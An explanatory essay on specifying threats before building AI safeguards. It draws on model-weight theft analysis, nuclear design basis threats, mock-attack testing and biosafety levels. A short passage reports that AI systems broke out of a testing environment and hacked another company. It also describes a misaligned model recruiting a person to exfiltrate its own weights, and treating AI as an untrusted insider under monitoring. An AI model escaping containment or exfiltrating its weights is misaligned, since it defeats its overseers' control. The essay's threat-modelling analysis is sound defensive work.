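# Specifying the threat before building AI safeguards

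## What does it mean to specify a threat before building a safeguard?

Specifying a threat means writing down who or what a safeguard must withstand before choosing the safeguard. Nuclear regulators do this with a "design basis threat", a description of the adversary that a plant's guards and barriers must be able to defeat. The equivalent in computer security is a threat model. The alternative is to build the strongest protection that time and money allow without specifying the attacker. AI developers face this choice when protecting their models from theft and when guarding against models that might act against the people who run them.

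### What a thief gains

A modern AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called model weights, which training adjusts until the model can write, reason or program. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both frontier models (the most capable of their time). Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

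Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the large cost of training the model and pays only the small cost of running it. Besides computing power, the thief needs only the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND judged the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights because it takes up far less space and many more employees have to know it.

Theft also ends the developer's control. A company that runs a model on its own machines can check who is using it, watch for abuse and cut off a customer. None of that exists on the thief's hardware. Developers also train models to turn down harmful requests, and that training travels with the file, but whoever holds the weights can train the model further and undo it. Nor can the developer take the copy back. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about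 Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. (Where a company publishes its weights on purpose, guarding any one copy is pointless.)

AI companies have other secrets that need different kinds of protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques behind AI progress, some of which are short enough for an engineer to reveal in a conversation at a party. Securing a server doesn't prevent that, so a threat model has to start by identifying what is worth stealing.

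### The parts of a threat model

Suppose a company keeps a full copy of a frontier model's weights on one server in a guarded data centre. The file of weights is the *asset*. The *adversary* is anyone who might try to steal or damage it. *Capability* is the people, skill, tools, money and time the adversary has. *Access* is what the adversary can already reach before the attempt, for example with a staff badge or a working login. *Intent* is what the adversary wants, and it changes the problem because a thief needs to get a huge file out of the building, while a saboteur only needs to damage it. *Consequence* is the harm if the attempt succeeds. *Residual risk* is the expected harm that remains after the chosen protection is in place.

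A written threat model for the server could then be as short as this:

> We protect the weights against a lone professional hacker who wants to sell a copy, has several weeks and $10,000, and has no existing access to our systems. If the hacker succeeded, the model would be permanently outside our control. We accept the risk from stronger attackers.

Three sentences, and a reader can already quarrel with them. Why only one hacker? Who decided to accept the rest?

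The meaning of "threat model" varies between fields. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a manual for people who write Internet standards, limits the term to the capabilities that designers assume an attacker can use against a resource. An engineer quoted this definition on a standards mailing list in *definitions?* (2019). The draft *Threat Modeling Guide* from W3C, the web's standards body, also includes the response to the threat.

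### How it differs from a risk assessment and from a list of measures

A threat model describes who could do what, while a risk assessment estimates how often anyone will try and how bad the result would be. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* builds an assessment from threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and harm, and treats risk as typically a function of the last two.

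Some invented numbers show why the distinction matters. Suppose a single attempt by a skilled hacker has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the weights, given the hacker's capability and the server's defences. If fifty such hackers each make one independent attempt in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. The extra attempts raise the risk even though the threat model stays the same. RAND's feasibility scores also apply to a single operation, and RAND warns that repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success.

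Threat modelling and risk assessment can go wrong separately, although Souppaya and Scarfone (2016), in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, called the first a form of the second. A company can describe an intelligence service's abilities accurately and still misjudge whether the service would target it. Estimates of likelihood are also less reliable than descriptions of the threat. NIST cautions that risk assessments are often imprecise and remain valid only for a limited time.

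A list of measures, such as "encrypt the disk, require a second login factor, lock the data centre", does not specify a threat. It may be good advice, but it doesn't show whether the measures are enough, or enough against whom. Souppaya and Scarfone offered their method so that organisations would not have to rely solely on such "best practice" lists. NIST's threat-modelling work on genomic data uses four questions: what are we working on, what could go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? The list of measures answers the third question, but the fourth is hard to answer without a written answer to the second.

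### One server, three attackers

Three different adversaries might target the same server. The descriptions of their means follow the classes of attack operation that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce from RAND's earlier work.

The opportunistic criminal is one person, broadly capable in computer security, with several weeks, up to $10,000 and some personal hacking infrastructure, but no foothold in the company. The bribed employee has far less money and expertise than a professional gang, but works at the company, perhaps as a senior researcher, and has a valid login. The foreign intelligence service can assign the equivalent of 100 specialists to this one operation for a year, with a budget of up to $10 million. It also has capabilities no criminal can buy, such as legal cover and the interception of communications networks. A leading state can run more than 100 operations of that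 size a year. For its few top priorities, it can commit about 1,000 people and $1 billion to a single operation over several years.

RAND lists every measure in the table below and assigns each to a security level based on the attacker it should stop. The verdicts follow from each attacker's resources and access.

| Measure | Opportunistic criminal | Bribed employee | Foreign intelligence service |
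|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt software updates, email filtering, hardware login keys | Closes the usual ways in | Little use, since the login is genuine | Necessary, far from sufficient |
| Encrypted storage with managed keys | Useful | Little use if the job includes using the keys | Necessary, far from sufficient |
| Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them | Mostly idle | Central | Necessary |
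| A second person's approval for sensitive access | Mostly idle | Central | Useful, though the service may recruit or impersonate both people |
| Hardware limit on how fast data can leave | Mostly idle | Useful against bulk copying | Central |
| Shielding against stray electronic signals | Wasted | Wasted | Useful |

The most important defense against the criminal is to do ordinary security thoroughly. At this level, RAND advises leaving no blind spots and getting email security, passwords and login checks right everywhere. Shielding the server room to stop anyone from reconstructing data from its electronic emissions would waste money, because an attacker with $10,000 and a few weeks is very unlikely to try that.

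The employee bypasses most of those defences by logging in. The company can guard against this by limiting how many people can access the weights directly, routing everyone else through software that never releases the file, and monitoring what they do. The file's size also helps if the hardware limits the transfer rate. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file would take nearly twelve days to copy out, which gives the company time to notice.

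Insiders are a practical worry. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes an alleged case. According to the complaint, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 hid a recorder in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room. Staff found it about two days later, and security cameras had captured the engineer near the room on several dates. The charge concerns intercepted conversations, not model weights or a bribe. Encrypting the weights server would not prevent this kind of recording, but searching the room could find the device, and RAND's measures against insiders include routine sweeps for unauthorised devices.

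Almost everything in the table is relevant against the intelligence service. It may know of a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could repair it, and installing updates promptly won't fix such a flaw. So the defender has to assume that some layer will fail, and isolate the server well enough for the next one to hold. The service can also bribe the employee. RAND found 38 ways to go after weights, including bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired, so a defence against a state has to cover insiders.

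Precautions designed for a strong attacker are mostly wasted against a weak one, but basic precautions are useful against both, because an intelligence service will also exploit simple weaknesses. Insiders don't fit this ordering. RAND's second security level, designed to stop criminals, leaves insiders out of its threat model, though it describes them as one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could fully meet that standard and still lose its model weights to an employee. Meeting a higher standard takes more than equipment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top levels of protection for research secrets to restrict travel, communication and collaboration enough to reshape how a company works.

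### Keeping attackers out and keeping an AI system in

All three attackers act from outside the model and want its file, while the model itself does nothing. A different problem arises if the AI system acts against its developer. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) separate the two problems by who the adversary is. In misuse, a person with bad intent wants the model's abilities, and securing the weights is part of the defence. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In case training fails to prevent this, the researchers propose a second line of defence that treats the AI system as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can reach and monitoring what it does.

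That makes the AI system most like the bribed employee, since it already has the access it needs to do useful work. Hardware login keys for staff don't address this threat, but a limit on outgoing data works against both a thief and a model that tries to send out its own weights. The two problems can also combine, as in Shah and colleagues' example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it get its weights out.

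In *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI's systems had broken out of a testing environment in July 2026 and hacked into another AI company. A barrier built only to keep outsiders out of OpenAI would not have stopped them, because they started inside it.

### The dispute over naming an adversary

Many security specialists hold that protection can be neither sized nor tested without a named adversary. A team told to make a system "as strong as possible" has no stopping point, because it can always add another guard or lock. Testers also don't know whom to imitate. A team with two weeks and a laptop will pass a server that a team with a year and $10 million would empty, and each result is correct for the kind of attacker that team represents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore ask what an organisation would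 need to secure X against an adversary with capability Y. RAND adds that without a shared way to calibrate threats, companies can reach "wildly different conceptions" of good security, which is tolerable when only their own money is at stake but much less so when a theft would endanger other people.

The opposing worry is that the specified adversary will be too weak, and that everyone will then build safeguards to the wrong standard. Much of the best evidence for this comes from RAND itself. Most of the operations by the strongest states that its national security interviewees knew of had never become public, so anyone who reasons from publicly known attacks will underestimate the threat. Analysts also tend to price an attack at what it would cost to develop from scratch, say $500,000 for a way to break into a web browser, when a state that already owns the tool pays far less to reuse it.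 And some capabilities are cheaper than specialists suppose. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

The Internet's threat model shows how a written assumption becomes outdated. Farrell (2019) pointed out that the version in common use assumed the computers at either end of a conversation were not compromised. Mass surveillance exposed a different gap, and Barnes, writing for the Internet Architecture Board, had to set out a further threat model for classes of attack that Internet engineers had not focused on. Both assumptions were explicit and reasonable when they were made.

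Harm can also occur without an adversary. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a US bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. Three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb were disengaged or useless by the end of the fall, and the last one held. Listing enemies would not have led designers to include that fourth mechanism. Ee and colleagues favour layers of protection organised by function, such as governance or insider security, because these give some resilience against threats nobody has foreseen. They concede that it is hard to set priorities among such activities or to tell how well they cover the threats, which is almost exactly the first camp's complaint. They regard the two approaches as complementary and would begin with the functional one.

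Defenders of specifying an adversary can reply that it need not be a weak one. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which writes standards for logging in to online services, deliberately gives the attackers in its model very broad capabilities. This addresses the concern that the specified adversary will be too weak, but nobody can write down a method of attack they have never heard of. Shah and colleagues argue that developers have to prepare for severe harms before there is clear evidence of the dangerous capabilities, because they cannot wait to observe the harm.

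How much this matters depends on the attacker. The experts RAND consulted agreed fairly closely on what amateurs, criminals and insiders can do, but much less on what states can do. A company that underrates a petty criminal can usually find out, pay for the damage and rewrite its threat model. If it underrates an intelligence service, it may be wrong by more, find out years later, and have no way to get the stolen model weights back.

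## How does nuclear security turn a threat into a design requirement?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, has had design basis threats in its regulations since 1979. Nuclear security therefore offers decades of evidence about what happens when a regulator describes an adversary and requires companies to defend against it. As with stolen model weights, the worst harm is permanent, because nobody can recover radioactive material once it has spread through the air.

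The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, has turned the practice into a procedure for governments. The current version, which states are not required to follow, is *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021).

### From intelligence reports to a written adversary

The procedure has five steps. In the table, "operators" are the companies or institutions that run nuclear sites.

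| Step | Who does it | Result | Where cost enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign roles | The government | A division of duties among agencies, the regulator and operators | What operators know about costs can influence who is responsible for which measures |
| Assess the national threat | Intelligence services, police, armed forces, ministries and the regulator | A confidential account of every credible adversary | No stated role |
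| Write the threat statement | An authority the government chooses, after hearing operators and other agencies | A design basis threat, or a simpler "representative threat statement" | Weighing costs against benefits can weaken the assumed adversary |
| Use it | Operators design protection and the regulator evaluates it, or the regulator writes detailed rules | A security plan, or a list of required measures | A design basis threat demands more money and expertise from both sides |
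| Keep it current | The same agencies, with operators reporting what they learn | A revised statement, if the threat has changed | A stronger adversary can mean upgrades to a working plant |

The national assessment draws on intelligence, police information, past attacks on nuclear sites and other infrastructure, operators' reports and the press. Analysts decide how far to trust each source and discard what they do not find credible. For each remaining adversary, the IAEA wants them to consider at least twenty attributes, including numbers, weapons, explosives, vehicles, money, computer skills, knowledge of the site, help from insiders and willingness to die. They should also consider credible capabilities that no adversary has yet demonstrated, because protection designed only for known threats may fail against later ones. The assessment can therefore cover some new threats, but only those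 the analysts can imagine.

The authority in charge then lists the targets where an attack could cause unacceptable radiological harm. It drops any adversary that could not cause such harm, or that has neither the motive nor the intention. The IAEA warns against dropping an adversary because a plant's existing guards would beat it, since the operator might later remove guards that the written threat gave no reason to keep. It also warns against lightly dismissing a very capable group that seems to have no interest in nuclear sites.

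Suppose two adversaries remain after screening, a gang with cutting tools that can open a vault in minutes and an extremist cell with explosives whose members expect to die. The authority groups similar adversaries into types and writes one set of attributes for each type. Each set must be one that a real group could have, so the authority can combine the gang's tools with the cell's explosives only if a single group could plausibly bring both. Otherwise the threat would include every adversary's best weapons, and operators would pay to stop an attacker who does not exist.

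The authority then adjusts this evidence-based description of the adversary for policy reasons. It may make the adversary stronger to allow for gaps in intelligence, to keep protection adequate as threats grow, or to maintain the confidence of the public and neighbouring states. It may also weigh the plant's benefit to society against the harm from a successful attack and the cost of protection, and compare the result with what society spends on guarding chemicals or biological agents. The IAEA expects caution to raise the assumed capabilities, and the cost-benefit comparison to lower them if it changes them at all. A reader of the finished description cannot tell which attributes came from intelligence and which from cost considerations.

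The IAEA suggests that governments consider designing a new nuclear plant against a stronger adversary than the current threat assessment supports, because doing so can avoid the cost of upgrades once the plant is running.

The authority tailors the attributes to the site's location and layout, then hears comments and settles the text. The IAEA's model is a form with one column for armed attackers and another for unarmed ones. It has blanks for the attackers' number, funding, inside help, tactics, planning skills, route, explosives and tools, and yes-or-no entries for theft, sabotage and willingness to kill or die. The completed form is a standard to build to, not a forecast. The IAEA's *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat* (2009), which the 2021 guide replaced, states that a design basis threat derives from intelligence but is not a statement about "actual, prevailing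 threats".

The regulator gives operators the design basis threat, which describes an adversary. Each operator works out with the regulator how that adversary might attack its own site. The operator then designs protection that is effective against those scenarios and describes it in a security plan, which the regulator evaluates.

For less dangerous material, governments often use a representative threat statement instead. The regulator does not tailor the statement to any one site or share the threat information with operators. It designs the protective measures itself and orders operators to adopt them. Operators receive a checklist, but the regulator has derived it from a written description of an adversary, so it at least knows what the measures should withstand.

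The IAEA suggests reviewing all of this every 12 to 18 months, and sooner if an attack anywhere changes the understanding of the threat. Governments can also agree in advance on extra measures for periods of elevated threat, which give some protection during a full revision.

### The US rule and the attackers beyond it

The United States publishes part of its design basis threat. eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* gives the text in force in July 2026. The text covers sabotage that would release radioactivity and theft of material suitable for weapons, and describes attackers with almost the same means in both cases. The NRC explained in its 2007 revision that the sabotage threat generally applies to power reactors, and both threats to the fuel plants with the most sensitive material.

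The attackers may come as one group through one entrance, or as several groups and individuals through several entrances. They have military training, know which equipment to destroy, and are willing to kill or die. They carry automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents, and use vehicles on land and water. Someone inside may give them information, let them in, disable alarms or join the fighting. The rule also covers an internal threat, a cyber attack, a truck bomb and a boat bomb. Attackers may coordinate either bomb with the assault. Some of these details were not in the original rule. CRS (2006), a report from the research service of the US Congress, listed changes that the NRC was then proposing, including multiple teams, attackers willing to die, water vehicles and a vehicle bomb combined with another assault.

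The public text doesn't specify the number of attackers or the size of their bomb. The NRC sends those details to plants in confidential orders, according to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Operators do not have to defend against every attacker. Since 1967 NRC regulations have excused plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. NRC officials told GAO that the original concern was a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. In 2003, when the NRC strengthened the threat that plants must defend against, it did not use this clause to exclude al-Qaeda. It reasoned that private guards cannot reasonably be expected to stop everything, and gave attack from the air as an example. Plants must have readily available measures to limit the damage from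 an air attack, but the federal government is mainly responsible for preventing one. Guards must keep the attackers they are responsible for from destroying or disabling vital equipment, but they do not have to defeat them.

The IAEA recommends the same kind of division. Each government sets a level of attacker capability above which it takes over the main responsibility, and it coordinates its response plans with the operator's. By that logic, protecting a company's model weights from a foreign intelligence service would be largely the government's responsibility. This only works if the government is ready to respond. The US mock attacks that GAO described did not directly test how the police would respond, because plant staff only simulated the call to them.

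### How a threat becomes a number

Security engineers commonly connect the adversary to the design with two formulas:

> Risk = probability of attack × (1 − system effectiveness) × consequence
>
> System effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

Interruption means that guards reach the attackers before they finish, and neutralisation means that the guards then stop them. The IAEA's attack scenarios give the attackers' route, the time each barrier takes to cross, and the chance that sensors detect the attackers on the way.

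At a hypothetical site, attackers must cross a fence, a building door and a vault door. Sensors detect them with probability 0.5 at the fence, 0.8 at the building door and 0.9 at the vault door. The attackers need another 400 seconds to finish once they are past the fence, 250 once past the building door and 100 once past the vault door. Guards arrive 200 seconds after an alarm.

If the first alarm comes at the vault door, the attackers will finish 100 seconds before the guards arrive, so only the sensors at the fence and the building door can alert them in time. If those two sensors work independently, the chance that both miss the attackers is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the probability of interruption is 0.9. If the guards win 80 per cent of the fights when they arrive in time, the system's effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

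Now suppose the attackers get a better cutting tool, which reduces the time they take to get from the building door through the vault door from 150 seconds to 50. Once past the building door, they need only 150 more seconds to finish, which is less than the guards need to respond. They need 300 seconds after the fence, so only the fence alarm gives the guards enough time. Interruption falls to 0.5 and effectiveness to 0.40, although the fences, doors, sensors and guards haven't changed.

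Other changes to the adversary or the site affect different parts of the sum:

| Change | Timely alarms | Interruption | Neutralisation | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fence, building door | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Better cutting tool | Fence | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Insider disables the fence alarm | Building door | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Cutting tool and insider together | None | 0 | Irrelevant | 0 |
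| Larger group of attackers | Fence, building door | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Operator installs a perfect vault alarm | Fence, building door | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The system keeps some effectiveness against the better cutting tool or the insider alone, but none against both together. The IAEA therefore wants scenarios to cover every credible combination of attributes, including collusion between insiders and outsiders. A perfect vault alarm would not help, because the guards would still arrive too late. Against the better cutting tool, it would be more effective to station guards close enough to arrive within 150 seconds, which would bring effectiveness back to 0.72.

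The probability of attack is much harder to estimate because no one can measure the chance of an event that has hardly ever happened. If the chance of an attack is one in a thousand per year and a success would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is $28 million a year at an effectiveness of 0.72 and $60 million at 0.40. If the true chance is ten times higher, so are both losses. With a design basis threat, the engineer does not need to estimate this probability. The authorities consider likelihood when they decide which adversaries to include, and the designer then assumes that the attack will come.

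The threat statement describes the adversary but not how effective the protection must be. US rules have required plants to defend with "high assurance" but have not set a public numerical threshold, so someone has to decide whether 0.72 meets that standard.

### How the regulator settled its threat after 2001

The NRC revised its design basis threat in April 2003, in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. It increased the number of attackers and the size of the vehicle bomb, and expanded the list of weapons. GAO examined the revision process and called it generally logical and well defined. Trained staff screened intelligence by asking which groups had used a capability, how often, in what kind of country, and against what kind of target.

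Staff had almost no intelligence about nuclear plants specifically, so they based the number of attackers on the size of known terrorist cells worldwide. They considered a larger number but rejected it because they thought a bigger cell would be more likely to be caught before it attacked. They also judged that several cells, like those involved on 11 September, would not necessarily attack one plant together. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO they had no information that contradicted this reasoning, but stressed how uncertain it was.

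In January 2003 the staff sent a draft to the industry, state governments and other federal agencies. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to the size of the bomb, to several weapons and to an insider who joins in the violence. Its arguments were partly about likelihood and partly about cost. It wrote that one weapon would make the plants' ballistic shielding obsolete, and that defending against another would cost $1 million to $7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year. To defend against the violent insider, each site would need equipment costing $2 million to $8 million and extra staff costing $5 million a year. The extra staff would have cost $325 million a year across the 65 sites then operating. In about four years that would match the $1.2 billion the industry said it had spent on all security improvements since the attacks.

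After the meetings, the staff reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and dropped some of the weapons. They kept the violent insider and one weapon that had been common in terrorist arsenals since the 1970s. The commissioners, who had the final vote, then removed that weapon and one other. Staff had reported that one of the two had been found in weapons caches in the United States and that the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners also lowered the weight each attacker could carry and let plants reduce the likelihood of an active insider through background checks, drug testing and psychological evaluations.

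NRC officials said the staff's changes resulted from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. GAO did not show otherwise, but it found that the process created the appearance that the NRC had changed the threat to fit what the industry considered reasonable and feasible to defend against. To save time, the same staff had analysed intelligence and collected industry comments simultaneously. The commissioners had no written criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably face. One voted to include a weapon in the threat partly because the defence against it seemed affordable. Another said that both weapons the commissioners removed were characteristic of an enemy of the United States.

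The IAEA's procedure allows cost to be considered, and GAO accepted that the commissioners could take account of what is reasonable. The problem was mixing judgements about cost with judgements about the threat. If staff leave out a weapon because terrorists are unlikely to have it, new intelligence can prove them wrong. But if they leave it out because the defence is expensive, the danger remains and someone else should be planning for it. A threat statement that does not separate these reasons makes the remaining risk look smaller than it is.

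Officials at the Energy Department, which runs its own nuclear sites, told GAO they had used intelligence similar to the NRC's to set the number of attackers. But the department's sabotage threat included several weapons that the NRC's did not, and plants would have needed substantial extra security against them.

GAO recommended that the NRC keep its threat analysts away from industry feedback and write down its criteria. The NRC accepted the first recommendation in practice. According to a later GAO update, other branches now collect comments, and only after the analysts have given senior management their initial assessment. Officials had resisted detailed criteria because they would reduce the commissioners' discretion.

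### The Energy Department's moving target

GAO's *Nuclear Security*, released in April 2004, found that the 2001 attacks had made the Energy Department's design basis threat obsolete and that the department took almost two years to replace it. The new version came out in May 2003, and sites had until the end of fiscal year 2006 to meet it. By spring 2004, GAO reported, the department had already agreed to re-examine some of the new version's key assumptions.

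GAO thought the 2006 deadline was probably unrealistic for some sites. The department had committed to defending against a stronger adversary, but it had been slow to issue guidance, draw up plans and budget for them. Part of the difficulty is inherent in the method, because a government can rewrite a threat statement within months, but walls, sensors and trained guards take years. If the statement changes at every review, a site may never finish building to any version of it. The NRC's commissioners recognised this in 2003 when they promised plants a period of "regulatory stability" after the new requirements.

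### Mock attacks

The NRC has tested plants with "force-on-force" exercises since 1991. In the version GAO observed, a professional team tried to reach the equipment it would have to destroy to cause a radioactive release, usually in three mock attacks over three days. The team could use only the number of people, weapons, explosives and tactics in the design basis threat, so passing did not show that a plant could stop stronger attackers. The NRC had recently approved a harder, voluntary exercise for plants that clearly won the first two mock attacks.

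By 1 November 2005 the NRC had tested 20 of the 65 sites against the 2003 design basis threat and reported that they had generally performed well. But GAO's auditors, who watched three inspections at two sites, judged the guards' ability to defend against that threat "at best questionable" at one of them. In one mock attack, leaked information about the scenario may have helped the guards. GAO concluded that it was too early to say that all plants could defend against the threat. Three inspections are too few to show how common such problems were, but they show that the exercises could find weaknesses that a written security plan would not.

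### The break-in at Y-12

The clearest failure involved intruders far weaker than any design basis threat. The Y-12 site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores the country's bomb-grade uranium for the Energy Department, which set its most demanding threat for sites with nuclear weapons or the material to make them. On 28 July 2012, three people cut through the perimeter fences, reached the building that housed the uranium and defaced it with spray paint and blood, Security Magazine reported. They were an 82-year-old nun and two other antiwar activists, according to *Security Snafu* (Liang, 2012).

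The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) attributes the breach to "troubling displays of ineptitude" in the response to alarms, a failure to maintain critical security equipment, and too much reliance on stopgap measures.

None of these faults came from underestimating the adversary, and a stronger design basis threat would not have corrected them. Every figure in the effectiveness calculation depends on someone maintaining the sensors and answering the alarms. If the guards at the invented site took 450 seconds to respond instead of 200, even the fence alarm would come too late and effectiveness would be zero, but the security plan would still list it as 0.72. A site can therefore meet a demanding standard on paper and fail to stop a much weaker intruder than the standard assumes.

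The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that, the day before a later written test of the guards, an inspector found a copy of it in the patrol vehicle of a guard-force official who was escorting him. Officials had to rewrite the test. Together with the earlier leak at a commercial plant, this suggests that an evaluator needs to keep the details of a test from the people being tested.

### Less testing against the same adversary

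In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided that the agency would stop leading mock attacks by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Each plant will then run its own exercise while the NRC observes. The NRC will still choose the target, and it said it would keep the authority to review and approve scenarios (NRC, 2026). It will stop labelling results "effective", "ineffective" or "indeterminate". Jeremy Groom, who heads the NRC's reactor office, argued that plants know their own layout best, which makes the scenarios more realistic, and that dropping the labels lets both sides concentrate on learning. He may be right, but the changes will also make it harder to compare plants or to tell whether results are getting worse.

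In June, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed a broader change. Power reactors would still have to protect against the design basis threat of sabotage, but the rule would drop the minimum of ten armed responders and let each plant work out how many it needs. Plants would run two tactical drills a year instead of four. They would still hold at least one full mock attack a year, but each guard would have to take part in one every three years instead of every year. The rule would also replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance", two terms that the commissioners decided in 2016 meant the same thing.

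Part of the proposal follows the logic of a design basis threat more closely than the old rule did. A plant would be exempt from most of the physical security rule if its operator can show that the design basis adversary could not cause a dangerous release, even with no guards, alarms or staff to intervene. The operator of a reactor with enough built-in protection would not have to hire guards just because older designs need them.

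The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how heavily it discounts later savings. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that owners could dramatically weaken their defences, making attacks that cause a meltdown more likely to succeed. The proposal was evidently still pending in late October, when the NRC completed a licensing rule, its first major reactor change under President Trump's 2025 reform order (gHale, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, 2026).

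These changes would not alter the adversary described in section 73.1, but they would allow a plant to have fewer guards and drills. The NRC would also no longer run the exercise that checks whether they are enough.

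## How do biological laboratories match containment to hazard?

Biological laboratories match their protection to the microbe, which has no intentions, and to the work people do with it. Containment means keeping the microbe away from staff and inside the building. Since the 1980s, many laboratories have used numbered containment levels. In 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) dropped the numbers from its manual, partly because they had encouraged countries to build laboratories they could not afford to run. AI developers have still borrowed the idea. Anthropic named its AI Safety Levels after the biological ones, and others have proposed a US hazard scale for AI and isolation classes for AI agents.

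### The four biosafety levels

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health publish the standard American reference, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. Each of its biosafety levels combines working practices, safety equipment and building features, and adds to the level below.

| Level | Typical agents | Practices | Equipment | Building |
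|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes that rarely harm healthy adults | Handwashing, no food at the bench, regular disinfection | Coats and gloves as needed | A door, a sink, surfaces that are easy to clean |
| BSL-2 | Causes of moderate disease, such as *Salmonella* | Training with pathogens, restricted entry during work | Safety cabinet for steps that splash or make fine droplets | Self-closing doors, eyewash, a means of sterilising waste |
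| BSL-3 | Causes of serious disease that people can catch by breathing, such as tuberculosis | Closer supervision, health checks for staff | Safety cabinet for all open work, respirators where needed | Two sets of doors, sealed surfaces, air that flows inward and does not recirculate |
| BSL-4 | Often fatal agents with no vaccine or treatment | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit, nobody works alone | Sealed cabinets with built-in gloves, or full suits with their own air supply | Separate building or isolated zone, two exhaust filters in series, treatment of all liquid waste |

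A biological safety cabinet is a ventilated workspace that draws air away from the worker and filters it. It helps protect the worker from infectious droplets that routine steps, such as mixing or spinning a tube, can release without anyone noticing.

### The agent and the activity

A separate scale, the risk group, classifies the organism itself. It also runs from 1 to 4, based on how badly the organism harms an infected person and how easily it spreads. Each country assigns its own risk groups, because an imported disease can be more dangerous than a local one if the population has no immunity to it.

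Risk groups and biosafety levels share the same numbers, which led laboratories to assume that group 2 agents always belong at BSL-2, group 3 agents at BSL-3 and so on (Kojima, Makison Booth and colleagues, *Risk-based reboot for global lab biosafety standards*, 2018). This assumption ignores what laboratories do with the agent. A sealed vial of a deadly virus endangers nobody until someone opens or breaks it, and a technician who grows litres of the virus runs a much greater risk than one who tests a killed sample.

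The containment required for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, depends on the procedure. In March 2020, WHO's *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2020) put diagnostic work that does not grow the virus, such as genetic testing and sequencing, at the equivalent of BSL-2, and growing the virus at BSL-3. A genetic test looks for fragments of the virus's genetic code, so the laboratory can kill the virus first. Growing the virus produces more live virus, and a higher concentration makes infection more likely and potentially more severe. By January 2021, WHO (2021) had added a third setting because people were already using rapid tests outside laboratories.

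Since December 2024, CDC's *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for working with SARS-CoV-2* (2024) has recommended a lower minimum, BSL-2, even for growing the virus. By then, vaccines, treatments and widespread immunity had reduced the harm that a laboratory infection was likely to do. CDC warns against extending the change to other coronaviruses. It also tells laboratories to consider extra precautions when they genetically modify SARS-CoV-2 or work with large volumes of it.

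### How the US manual sets a level

The US manual keeps the four levels but has laboratories assess the risk before choosing one. The laboratory first considers how the agent spreads, how small a dose can infect, how severe the disease is, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. It then looks at the procedure, including the volume and concentration of the agent and any use of needles, animals or equipment that creates droplets. After that, it chooses a biosafety level and any additional precautions. A biosafety specialist or committee reviews the choice before work begins. The laboratory continues to check its staff's skills and its equipment, and regularly revisits the assessment.

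Suppose a hospital wants to start growing tuberculosis bacteria from patients' samples instead of only looking at them under a microscope. A scheme based on risk groups would assign the same containment level as before, because the agent is the same. But the procedure is very different, so the hospital has to start its risk assessment again.

CDC describes the manual's core principle as "protocol-driven risk assessment" and acknowledges that no single document could cover every combination of risk and precaution. The manual is advisory, although CDC recognises that some people use it as a regulation. This is understandable, because an inspector can check a list of building features much faster than a laboratory's reasoning.

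### Why WHO gave up fixed levels

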